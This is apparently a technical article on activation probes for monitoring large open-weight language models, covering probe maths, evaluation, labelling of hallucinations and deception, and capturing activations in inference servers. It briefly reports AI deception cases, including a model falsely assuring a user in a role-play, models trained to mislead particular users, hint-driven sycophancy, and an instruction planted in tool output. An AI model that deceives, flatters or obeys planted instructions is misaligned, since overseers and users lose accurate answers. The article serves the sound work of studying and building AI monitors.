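# Activation probes for monitoring large open-weight language models during generation

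## What an activation probe is and what it reads

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes internally as input and estimates whether something specified in advance is present, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, an invented fact, or an intention to deceive. Its builders train it on labelled examples without changing the language model. It then runs alongside the model and scores the text the model reads or writes. The usual alternative is a text monitor, a separate language model or classifier whose only input is the text of the exchange.

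### How a transformer turns text into activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer works on tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. A program splits the text into tokens, and the model looks up a vector for each one, which is a list of numbers whose length is called the model's width. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A model with 70 billion parameters typically has a width of 8,192.

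The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, around 80 in a model of that size. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information into a token's vector from the vectors of earlier tokens, so that "bank" after "river" ends up with a different vector from "bank" after "savings". A feed-forward step then works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there, so that if h is the vector on entering a layer and u is the sum of that layer's updates, the vector on leaving it is

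h + u.

Every layer adds its output to this running vector, which is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer for one token. A 1,000-token conversation in an 80-layer model therefore produces 80,000 activations of 8,192 numbers each.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. It appends that token to the text and repeats. The model first processes all the existing text in bulk, a phase called prefill, which is fast because the tokens are already known. It then produces new tokens one at a time, a phase called decode, in which each new token needs its own pass through all the layers. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they do not change as the text grows, and a probe can score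 each token once, when it arrives. Prefill activations are enough to check prompts, but the probe has to run during decode to stop an answer halfway through.

Probes usually read the residual stream because later layers take their input from it. It also holds information that the model's next word does not reveal. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists what earlier researchers had recovered from internal states with simple classifiers: the grammatical structure of a sentence, factual associations, whether a statement is true, and, in cases where the model had given a wrong answer, the correct one, which a text monitor could not have found in the output.

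### The simplest probe

The simplest useful probe is a logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The number b shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any total z to a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a probe on a toy model of width 3 has weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and bias b = −1. For a token with activation h = (0.9, 0.2, 0.4), the total is 1.8 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.8, and the sigmoid of 0.8 is 0.69. For a second token with h = (0.1, 0.6, 0.2), the total is 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.1 − 1 = −1.3, which gives 0.21. The probe scores the first token as more likely to belong to the target class, mainly because the first entry of its activation is large and w puts the most weight there.

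To train the probe, the builder runs labelled examples through the model, saves the activations, and adjusts w and b until positive examples score near 1 and negative examples score near 0. The model's own weights stay fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016) point out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that training a linear probe is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best, as it can when the probe has several layers.

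The vector w can be thought of as a direction. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary model of three neurons. A researcher collects the model's activations for many texts about cats, averages them and gets (0.8, 0, 0.35). The closer a new activation points to that direction, the more likely it is that cats are involved. Logistic regression finds its direction by separating positives from negatives instead of averaging, but w can be interpreted in the same way. The blog also notes that the direction depends on which contexts the researcher collected. If the model represents cats as pets differently from cats in biology, a probe built from texts about pet cats may miss cats in biology texts.

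In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) start from this formula to build a monitor for Anthropic's Claude models, and apply it at every token. More elaborate probes replace the weighted sum with a small neural network or combine many tokens before scoring.

The score p is often unreliable as a probability. If half the training examples were harmful but only one in 100,000 real exchanges is, a score of 0.69 does not mean a 69% chance of harm. It is safer to use p to rank exchanges and to measure separately how the probe performs at a given cut-off.

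### Measuring how well it works

Suppose a probe scores ten exchanges, of which four are harmful and six harmless. The harmful ones receive 0.94, 0.81, 0.62 and 0.35. The harmless ones receive 0.70, 0.41, 0.30, 0.22, 0.12 and 0.05. To turn these scores into decisions, the operator picks a threshold, the score above which the probe raises an alarm. Recall is the share of true cases that the probe flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The two move together:

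| Threshold | Harmful flagged | Recall | Harmless flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 0.33 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 6 | 33% |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises the ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Here, the four positive and six harmless exchanges form 24 pairs. The positive exchanges at 0.94 and 0.81 each scored above all six harmless ones, the one at 0.62 scored above five, and the one at 0.35 scored above four. The positive exchange therefore scored higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. Random guessing would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

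AUROC is the figure researchers report most readily, but it can make a monitor look better than it is. Almost all live traffic is harmless, and a false positive rate of 1% on a million harmless exchanges produces 10,000 false alarms. The operator therefore cares about recall at thresholds far stricter than any in the table, and two probes with the same AUROC can have very different recall at those thresholds.

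### What it costs

A probe takes little extra computation because it reads activations that the model already computes to produce text, so the only added work is the probe's own arithmetic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language account of the company's system, describes these activations as "used, then discarded".

For a vector of width 8,192, the probe's weighted sum takes 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 16,000 operations per token. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion. The probe increases the computation by about one part in 8.5 million. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only those count. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion at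 a time performs about 64 billion operations per token, and the probe's share is still negligible.

A text monitor, by contrast, has to run a second model over the same words. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that this could double the cost if the second model is as capable as the first. They report that their own probes are more than 10,000 times cheaper than a language-model monitor. That ratio is smaller than the one from the arithmetic above, but the two are not directly comparable, because their probes do more than a single weighted sum and the comparison is with the cost of a monitor, not of the monitored model.

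A complete monitoring system uses more compute than the probe alone. Anthropic estimates that its system adds about 1% to compute on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, presumably because a larger classifier rechecks whatever the probe flags. Operation counts also leave out the work of saving and moving activations, which can be a substantial burden during training.

### Why published weights matter

A company that sells access to a closed model returns text, and sometimes the probabilities of a few likely tokens, but not the activations. An outsider can therefore build a text monitor for the model but not a probe. Whoever runs an open-weight model controls the program that computes its layers, and can add a few lines of code to copy the residual stream at a chosen point. University groups, auditors and hosting companies can all do this without asking the developer.

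People who download the weights can also run the model without a probe. Probes on open-weight models therefore help those who want to monitor, such as a company that hosts the model for its customers, but do not constrain a user with suitable hardware. Much of the engineering for live use also comes from work on closed models, where outsiders cannot repeat the measurements.

### From diagnostic tool to safety monitor

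Researchers first used probes to study word vectors, a purpose unrelated to safety. *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method by Belinkov (2021), traces it to two 2015 papers in which researchers trained classifiers to find out which grammatical and semantic properties the vectors contained. A year later, Alain and Bengio applied the idea to image recognition and named the classifiers "probes". They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, and insisted that taking a measurement must not affect what is being measured.

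They placed a probe after every block of ResNet-50, an image classifier that also works by adding each block's output to a running total, and trained each one to name the object in the picture. The probes' error rate fell almost continuously, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. In another experiment, they built a deliberately bad 128-layer network with a shortcut that let the signal skip the first half. The network trained successfully and looked healthy by the usual measures, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the first half.

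For some years, researchers mostly used probes to study what networks represent. By 2024, they had begun to propose them for live oversight. *Activation Monitoring*, an abstract from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, reported that simple probes were competitive with strong text classifiers in accuracy and false positive rate. It also reported that the two kinds of monitor made different mistakes, which suggests that running both catches more than running either alone.

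Deployment followed in 2026. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed probes now used in user-facing versions of Gemini to catch prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. Anthropic ran its system for a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in what Cunningham and colleagues call a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system runs alongside the live one without affecting users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published in July 2026, describes newly added "activation classifiers" that can intervene during generation to stop unsafe answers. These classifiers appear to be probes under another name. All three companies were monitoring their own closed models.

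### Decodable does not mean used

If a probe for deception reaches an AUROC of 0.95, the activations contain information from which a classifier can predict the label. This does not show that the model has a representation of deceiving and acts on it. Belinkov attributes this limitation to the procedure, in which researchers train the model first and the probe afterwards. Training the probe does not test how the model uses its activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that some of the information may be left over from earlier processing and not used in any later computation.

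Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this directly in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and trained one set only on past-tense sentence pairs, so that tense could not help with the task. They then trained probes to tell past from present. On one of these networks the probe was right 82.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the same design trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Most of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with, since in a further comparison, a probe on a network of the same design that started with random word vectors was right only 60% of the time.

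Those were small networks of a kind that predates transformers, so we can learn little from the exact figures about a model with 70 billion parameters. But Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reached a similar conclusion on BERT, an early transformer. They removed a property such as part of speech from the model's representations and measured how much worse it predicted words. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the model's predictions depended on it.

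Some probes do find information that the model uses. Belinkov also describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's internal states, and the model then did better on sentences designed to test whether verbs agreed with their subjects. Identifying which probes find such information requires an intervention like this one, because a probe's accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe finds.

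Relying on a correlation is less of a problem for monitoring than for science, because a correlation is enough to raise an alarm for as long as it holds. But if the signal a probe detects plays no role in the model's behaviour, the correlation is less likely to hold when the traffic changes, and an alarm from a "deception probe" is by itself weak evidence about what the model was going to do.

*Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that a low probe score is poor evidence that the information is absent, though a probe's success is good evidence that it is present. When a probe fails, the information may be at another layer or in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

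## Choosing what to detect and labelling examples

Training a probe finds whatever rule separates its positive examples from its negative ones, so the labelled examples determine which internal state it detects, regardless of what the target is called. If every harmful request in the training set came from a web forum and every harmless one from a textbook, a rule that distinguished forum prose from textbook prose would fit the labels perfectly, and the resulting "harm probe" might measure informality.

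A probe trained on one task may not work on another. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) trained probes to detect hallucinations, which they defined as statements unsupported by the source material in the prompt. They used three tasks: summarising news, replying in a dialogue using a given fact, and describing a restaurant from a list of attributes. Probes generalised poorly from one task to another. Each probe may have learned quirks of its own task, or the tasks may have no signal in common, and the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that both linear probes and more elaborate detectors have near-random performance outside the training distribution.

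### What could prove a label right

Whether a request is harmful can be judged from its text alone, so a careful reader with a written policy can supply the ground truth. A classifier can replace the reader. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, had six open-weight models respond to prompts from two safety datasets and used Llama Guard, Meta's open-weight safety classifier, to label each exchange safe or unsafe. Ordinary linear probes predicted those labels with average AUROCs of 0.965 and 0.886. These figures measure agreement with Llama Guard, so a probe could score perfectly while reproducing all of Llama Guard's mistakes.

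Labelling an answer as right or wrong requires a source outside the text, such as an answer key, a calculator or a search engine. The builder also has to choose which outcome the probe should predict. On multiple-choice questions, Bakker and Louizos separate the option the model is about to choose from the option that is correct. Just before the answer, probes predicted the model's choice almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.995). They predicted the correct option less well on two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, where the AUROC was 0.894. An operator who wants to catch errors needs a third label, which records whether the model's answer matches the key. Bakker and Louizos use that label for mathematics problems, where a probe that read the first 128 tokens of a solution predicted with an AUROC of 0.779 whether the final answer would be correct.

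An intention to mislead is a supposed state of the model, and labellers can't determine it from the text or its outcome alone. A false sentence can be a mistake, a line of fiction or a lie. Telling these apart would require knowing the model's beliefs and goals, which nobody can look up.

Researchers can partly explain a model's answer by running the model twice. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) asked models a two-choice question in a neutral form, then again with a hint about the answer the user preferred. In a second task, the addition was an instruction planted in a tool's output. They kept the cases in which the model gave the suggested answer, and labelled a case positive if the model had answered differently in the neutral run. This label reliably shows that the hint changed the answer, but not why. The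 model might have been flattering the user or treating the hint as evidence.

### Why intent is the hardest label

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have the examples they would need to test a detector of strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. Much deceptive behaviour could instead be reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have a theory about what its owner believes, or may just have learned that whining opens doors. The second explanation probably fits better for a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice. To tell strategy from reflex, researchers have to change the circumstances, for example by making the owner visibly sceptical, and see whether the behaviour adapts.

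Role-play makes labelling harder still, because researchers often get models to deceive by putting them in a story. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model plays an agent guarding secret documents under the White House, and the President asks after an incident whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured him that it was, and described its own rigid posture and steady voice. MASK's procedure would label this dishonest, but the model may have been writing a character's lines, as a novelist does, without trying to deceive anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, the larger and newer ones rated most of the MASK settings unconvincing. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have prompted the suspicion.

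Researchers often establish a model's belief in one conversation and then label a contradiction in another as a lie, but a prompt can also change what the model treats as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Alibaba's model Qwen. Gemini kept to that identity and was hard to talk out of it. An instruction to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was honest and a "deceptive" label would be wrong.

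There are two common ways around the problem, both of which Smith and colleagues consider useful but incomplete. One is to ignore intent and label known falsehoods, cases where the model asserts something it otherwise treats as false. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, but the builder still has to decide what to do about fiction and establish what the model believes. The other is to label an example deceptive when the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, states a plan to deceive. These labels are rarely ambiguous, but any deception the model does not write down is labelled honest, and a probe can do well on such a set by detecting mentions of deception rather than deception itself.

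It seems wise to name a probe after what its labels measured, such as "the answer changed after a hint" rather than "sycophancy". The first is a less exciting target, but a builder can check whether it happened.

### Four ways to get labels

The cheapest method is to have a language model write and label the examples. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. This method can produce thousands of dialogues on any subject, including ones too rare or dangerous to collect from users. However, the dialogues all have one model's writing habits, which may differ between the two classes.

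Minimal pairs, which are two examples that differ only in the words that decide the label, address that problem. CH-Wang and colleagues built something close to this from restaurant descriptions. One description places the Clowns pub near a restaurant called The Sorrento, and the prompt lists the name, the type (pub) and the location. Removing the type from the prompt makes the description's claim that Clowns is a pub unsupported. The response is identical in both versions, so a probe reading it cannot infer the label from its vocabulary or length and has to pick up its relation to the prompt. The two examples can also differ in an instruction to answer honestly or dishonestly.

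However, an edit can make the source bizarre. In one of the dialogue examples, the altered source calls Elvis Presley one of the least well-known musicians of the 20th century. A probe could learn to detect bizarre content in the prompt, which correlates with the label in this dataset but may not elsewhere.

Answer keys can be used to label outcomes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) sampled five answers to each question from the trivia dataset TriviaQA and had a language model compare them with the key. They kept only questions that the monitored model got right all five times or wrong all five times. This removes lucky guesses, but it also removes questions the model answers inconsistently, so a test built this way is probably easier than monitoring live traffic.

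Labelling individual tokens takes the most work. A label on a whole 500-token answer does not show which tokens contain the error, and a probe that runs during generation has to react when the error occurs. CH-Wang and colleagues asked annotators to mark the smallest stretch of text that would need to change. Three people annotated each response, and a token counted as hallucinated if at least two had marked it. Agreement was only moderate even on the coarser question of whether a response contained any hallucination. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.39 to 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

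### Text from the monitored model and text from elsewhere

On-policy data is text that the monitored model wrote itself. Off-policy data comes from elsewhere, such as a person, another model or an edited document. The builder can still collect activations for off-policy text by feeding it through the monitored model, but the model might never have produced that text itself. Researchers tested most early probes for falsehood only in this easier setting, generally on responses written by people, according to *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*.

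CH-Wang and colleagues measured how much worse probes perform when trained on such text. They trained one set of probes on responses written by Llama 2 13B and another on human-written responses made unsupported by editing either the response or its source. They tested both sets on the model's own responses. The scores below are F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged cases that are real). The guessing column gives the best score from flagging responses at random at a fixed rate.

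| Task | Guessing | Trained on edited text | Trained on the model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Dialogue replies | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

On restaurant descriptions, the probe trained on edited text did no better than guessing when tested on the model's own output. The same kind of probe scored 0.99 when CH-Wang and colleagues trained and tested it on edited text, so a builder who tested only on edited text would have missed the failure. Part of the gap for news summaries may come from a smaller edited training set and different labelling instructions, but for the other two tasks they matched the training set sizes. *HACK* (2025) also reports that a probe trained on data not specific to the model was worse at detecting that model's own hallucinations.

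Training a probe on text from another language model seems to reduce its performance much less than training it on human-written text edited to contain errors. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on Mistral-Small-24B with answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, and its AUROC was within 0.02 of that of a probe trained on Mistral's own answers. CH-Wang and colleagues found no significant difference when they ran the 13B model's responses through the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2 and trained probes on the resulting activations. My best guess is that the difference arises because planted errors do not resemble the errors models make, whichever model makes them. But the edited text was also human-written, which could explain the difference too.

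These results concern errors that can be checked against a source or the world, so the label stays the same whoever wrote the text. A label about the monitored model's own conduct, such as whether a hint changed its answer, has to come from that model's runs. Even then, a monitor may not need the exact computation that produced the answer. Oldfield and colleagues replayed each exchange in altered forms and trained a separate monitor on each form. With Qwen3-14B, the AUROC was 0.96 on the original run, 0.95 when they kept the words but changed the chat formatting, and 0.88 when they paraphrased the input. Across all their settings, the original run beat the best altered version by at most 0.014. They used adapters that read the whole conversation, and trained and tested each one on the same kind of replay, so the figures do not show how well a simple probe trained on one kind of text would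 work on another.

A model that reliably refuses harmful requests produces few harmful answers, so builders often have to train the probe on text the model didn't generate. In that case it makes sense to save the few on-policy examples, which the model did generate, for testing.

### Labelling invented facts in long answers

Obeso and colleagues wanted a probe that flags invented names, dates and citations while a model writes a long answer. They chose these items, which they call entities, because each one occupies specific tokens. A claim may spread over a sentence, so a monitor can't check it until the sentence ends.

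The researchers began with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for detailed factual answers, and added about ten times as many prompts on specialist topics, famous people, research citations and court cases. The monitored model answered the prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence and labelled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinated and discarded any entity they could not match to the original text. Each token within an entity took that entity's label, and all other tokens counted as negative.

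The linear probe is the logistic regression from the previous section, applied to each token at a layer about 95% of the way through the model. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. Training uses the same idea, because in "born in 2002" perhaps only the final digits are wrong, and punishing the probe for a low score on "born" would teach it the wrong thing. The training loss is

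(1 − ω) × token loss + ω × entity loss,

where the token loss compares every token with its label and the entity loss compares only the highest-scoring token with the entity's label. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe starts with plenty of feedback and later concentrates on the most telling token.

The second design adds LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices, to the layers below the probe. The adapters shift the activations so that the target becomes easier to detect. Because this changes the monitored model, the design is not a probe in the strict sense.

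The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, with smaller replications on Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B. Training for the two Llama models drew on about 25,000 labelled answers from all five, so nearly two-thirds of the text used for the 70B model was off-policy. The baselines measured uncertainty. Two of them used the model's probabilities for the next token. The third, semantic entropy, samples ten continuations, groups those that mean the same thing and measures how widely the groups spread. For Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROCs were:

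| Test set | Best uncertainty baseline | Linear probe | With adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (medical, not in training) | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (not in training) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The advantage is largest on long answers. On the 8B model, the best baseline slightly outperformed the linear probe on both TriviaQA and MATH, but it did not outperform the version of the probe with adapters.

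The adapter scores come from a setting that only lightly restrains changes to the model. With this setting on Llama-3.1-8B, a judge model preferred the altered model's answers to the original's in 34.4% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model's output raised this to 52.8% and lowered the AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.890, so that version is probably the better choice for anyone who wants adapters.

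The MATH result is surprising because the solutions contain no entities and the training data contained no mathematics problems of this kind. The researchers scored each solution by its highest-scoring token, and the probe still separated correct solutions from incorrect ones, which suggests that it detects something broader than invented names. On the 8B model, probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of short-answer probes when tested on short answers, but short-answer probes scored about 0.10 below long-answer probes on long answers, however much short-answer data they were trained on. Trivia labels are therefore a poor substitute for labelled long answers, although they are easier to collect. The broad range of prompts may explain why these probes transferred when those of CH-Wang and colleagues did not, but the researchers did not test this explanation directly.

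The reliability of the long-answer scores depends on the labels, which the same pipeline produced for both training and testing. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. The researchers also planted 904 errors in rephrased Wikipedia passages. The pipeline caught 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities taken from unaltered text. At those rates, if a set of answers contained 200 invented entities and 800 real ones, the pipeline would catch about 161 of the invented ones and wrongly flag about 126 real ones, so 44% of its "hallucinated" labels would be wrong. Since "Insufficient Information" counts as hallucinated, many of those errors may be obscure but true facts. A probe that partly measures obscurity would then score well on a test set with the same bias. The results on TriviaQA and MATH offer some reassurance because their labels come from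 answer keys.

Even at face value, the accuracy is modest for live use. At a false positive rate of 10%, the adapter version found about 72% of the invented entities in LongFact answers. In another test, Llama-3.3-70B abstained from a short factual question whenever a token's score passed 0.5. This raised its accuracy on attempted questions from 27.9% to 50.4%, but reduced the share of questions it attempted from 76.1% to 19.1% and lost about half of its correct answers.

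### A checklist for auditing labels

These checks need no activations, so a builder can run them before paying to collect any.

- Label noise: have someone relabel a random sample without seeing the existing labels, and plant known errors to find out what the labeller misses. Use more than 50 examples if possible. With 84% agreement on 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. Look at whether the mistakes share a pattern, since a probe can learn a consistent mistake.
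- Cue words on one side: train a simple classifier on word counts alone. If it separates held-out examples well, read the words it relies on, then rewrite or remove the examples they give away. McKenzie and colleagues filtered out examples dominated by words such as "minor" and "trivial".
- Length differences: rank the examples by number of tokens and compute the AUROC of that ranking, which should be close to 0.5. Check prompts and responses separately. Deleting an attribute from a restaurant prompt, for instance, leaves the response alone but shortens the prompt in the unsupported version only. Length matters especially when the final score is the highest of all token scores, because a longer text has more chances to produce a high one.
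- Balance of sources: count positives and negatives within each source. In the data from CH-Wang and colleagues, 70% of the model's dialogue replies contained a hallucination, compared with 28% of its news summaries. In an equal mixture of the two, a classifier that recognised only the task would reach an AUROC of about 0.71 without detecting a single hallucination. Equalising the classes within each source removes that shortcut.

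## Collecting activations from a model that spans many GPUs

Once the examples have labels, the builder can collect their activations. On a small model this takes a few lines of code. PyTorch, the library behind most open-weight models, lets a programmer attach a hook to any layer. A hook is a function that runs whenever the layer finishes. It receives the layer's output and can save it to disk.

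The largest models need several GPUs, and ordinary research code runs them slowly. The announcement of *vLLM-Lens*, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute for reading activations at this scale, estimates that Hugging Face Transformers, the usual research library, is about ten times slower than vLLM. vLLM and SGLang are open-source inference servers, programs that run a model for many users at once. A live monitor has to work inside a server like these because that is where users' requests are processed. Both servers get their speed from techniques that prevent a simple hook from working.

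### What goes wrong with a simple hook

An inference server joins the tokens of all current requests end to end, so one pass through the model processes them all. If three prompts have 5, 3 and 4 tokens, a layer outputs a table of 12 rows, one vector per row, with no marker where each prompt begins. Requests also join and leave between passes, so row 6 may belong to a different request each time. To match rows to requests, the hook has to read the server's records. *vLLM-Lens* reads two of them, a list of the rows at which requests start and a list of request identifiers.

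Servers also split long prompts into chunks to limit memory use and keep scheduling smooth. With chunks of 8,000 tokens, a 20,000-token document takes three passes, and the token at position 17,000 is at position 1,000 of the third chunk. A hook that counts from the start of each pass records the wrong position.

In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of the weights and computes part of a layer's update, so a hook can save incomplete updates or duplicate copies of the full one. Suppose two GPUs compute the partial updates (1, 4) and (2, −1). The full update is their sum, (3, 3), which the GPUs obtain by exchanging and adding their parts. A hook that runs before the exchange saves (1, 4) on one GPU and (2, −1) on the other, and a probe can't use either. A hook that runs after the addition saves (3, 3) on both GPUs.

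The most serious obstacle for live monitoring is the CUDA graph, a pre-recorded sequence of GPU operations. Without one, the CPU launches each operation separately, and during decode the operations are so short that launching them takes up much of the time. The server avoids this by recording the whole sequence once and replaying it with a single launch. *CoRun* (2026) explains that a replay must use the same operations and memory addresses, so servers record graphs for a range of batch sizes and pad each batch up to the nearest one. For example, a batch of 31 tokens runs in the graph for 32, with one dummy token added. An ordinary hook never runs during a replay because it is Python code on the CPU, and the replay includes only the recorded GPU operations.

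Tools that depend on hooks get around this by turning the graphs off. *ProbeX*, an open-source project that runs probes on live servers, found that doing so raised the time per output token by 194% in vLLM and 76% in SGLang with one request at a time.

Copying the data out can also stall the server if the GPU has to wait for each copy to finish. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026), Yu, Xiong and colleagues measured the delay with the plug-in from *vLLM Hook v0* (2026). At just one request per second, users waited 152 to 252 milliseconds for the first token, compared with 12 to 34 without the plug-in. The plug-in copied every layer's activations to CPU memory and prevented graph replay, so waiting for copies accounts for only part of the delay.

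### Three billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (February 2026) describes how the company collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire wanted them for a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large set of interpretable features and needs far more data than a probe does. The collection steps would be the same for a probe.

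Goodfire modified SGLang and used only prefill. The model's responses were already written before collection began, and the server processed them in bulk as if they were prompts. Later tokens don't affect earlier activations, so prefill produces the same activations as generating the text token by token, apart from rounding. Goodfire also didn't need to support CUDA graphs, which matter mainly during decode.

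The pipeline has four steps:

1. Read the residual stream just after the feed-forward step has added its update. By then the GPUs have merged their partial results, so the vector is complete and nobody has to assemble it from pieces.
2. Copy the vectors to a reserved area of GPU memory. This copy is fast because the data stays on the GPU, and the model can carry on with the next layer. The program also places a small record in a queue in CPU memory, saying where the copy is, which tokens it covers and how to tell when it is complete.
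3. A separate CPU thread waits for the copy to finish, then moves it to pinned memory, a region of CPU memory that the GPU can transfer data to directly. The model keeps running in the meantime.
4. Another thread splits each batch back into separate texts, adds each chunk's starting position to recover the true token positions, attaches identifiers, compresses the result and writes it to disk.

*vLLM-Lens* also reads the merged stream, and saves only the first GPU's copy. Yu and colleagues' tool, DMI-Lib, instead has each GPU export whatever it holds with a tag identifying the part, and other software joins the parts later. This is more work when only the residual stream is needed, but it also covers quantities that stay split between GPUs.

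Goodfire collected activations at 14,000 tokens per second on a node of eight GPUs. At that speed, 3 billion tokens take about two and a half days on one node, or six hours on ten. Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week. It does not report the server's speed without collection, so we can't tell how much collection slowed the model.

The storage needed for one layer is

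tokens × width × bytes per number.

Goodfire does not state the model's width. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* gives 7,168 for its successor, and if K2 Thinking has the same width and each number takes 2 bytes, the total is

3,000,000,000 × 7,168 × 2 = 43 terabytes.

Goodfire reports that one layer's activations take up about 33 terabytes after compression, 23% less than the uncompressed estimate. Storing activations from 60 layers would take about 2.6 petabytes before compression.

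A probe needs only a small fraction of the activations a model produces. Suppose a builder has 25,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each and a model of width 8,192. Storing one layer's activations takes 410 gigabytes for every token, or 410 megabytes for only the last token of each answer. If the builder keeps only the last token, they will have to run the model again to train a probe that reads other tokens.

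Copying activations must not make the model wait. At 14,000 tokens per second, one layer produces only about 200 megabytes per second, far less than the connection between a GPU and a CPU can carry, but collecting from many points at once can exceed that capacity. When Yu and colleagues turned on all 325 of their collection points during prefill, the connection could not keep up and prefill took roughly seven to eight times as long.

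Builders no longer have to write all of this themselves, because vLLM has included an extraction feature since version 0.18. Schmitt-Ulms's *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* describes how it stores activations in the same memory system that the server uses for attention, which already handles merged batches and chunks. The feature saves only prompt tokens, so the builder has to feed finished answers back in as prompts, as Goodfire did. ProjectDMX, which makes the rival DMI-Lib, measured a 20% to 42% loss of prefill speed with the feature in *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*. That slowdown seems acceptable for building a dataset overnight.

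*vLLM-Lens* is better suited to testing existing probes on very large models. It ran three lie-detection probes over 371 role-playing examples with Kimi K2.5, another trillion-parameter model, in 4 minutes 26 seconds on four nodes with four H100 GPUs each. It returns activations only after the model finishes an answer, so it cannot stop an answer partway through.

### Running the probe during decode

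The operator can score tokens during decode with CUDA graphs still on by making the probe part of the graph. *ProbeX* inserts a small GPU operation into the chosen layer before the server records its graphs. Every replay then copies that layer's residual stream to a fixed address in GPU memory, without involving the CPU. A second GPU operation can multiply the copy by the probe's weights, so that only the scores have to leave the GPU. With 64 users and a width of 8,192, the scores take up 256 bytes at 4 bytes each, compared with a megabyte for the activations.

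Copying the activations added roughly 0% to the time per output token on both vLLM and SGLang, excluding the time to score them. *ProbeX* built a version that copies and scores in a single operation, but compared its speed only with other ways of doing the same calculation, and found no difference at the batch sizes typical of decode. Scoring is unlikely to add much, since a linear probe does so little arithmetic. These are one project's own measurements, on models of up to 70 billion parameters.

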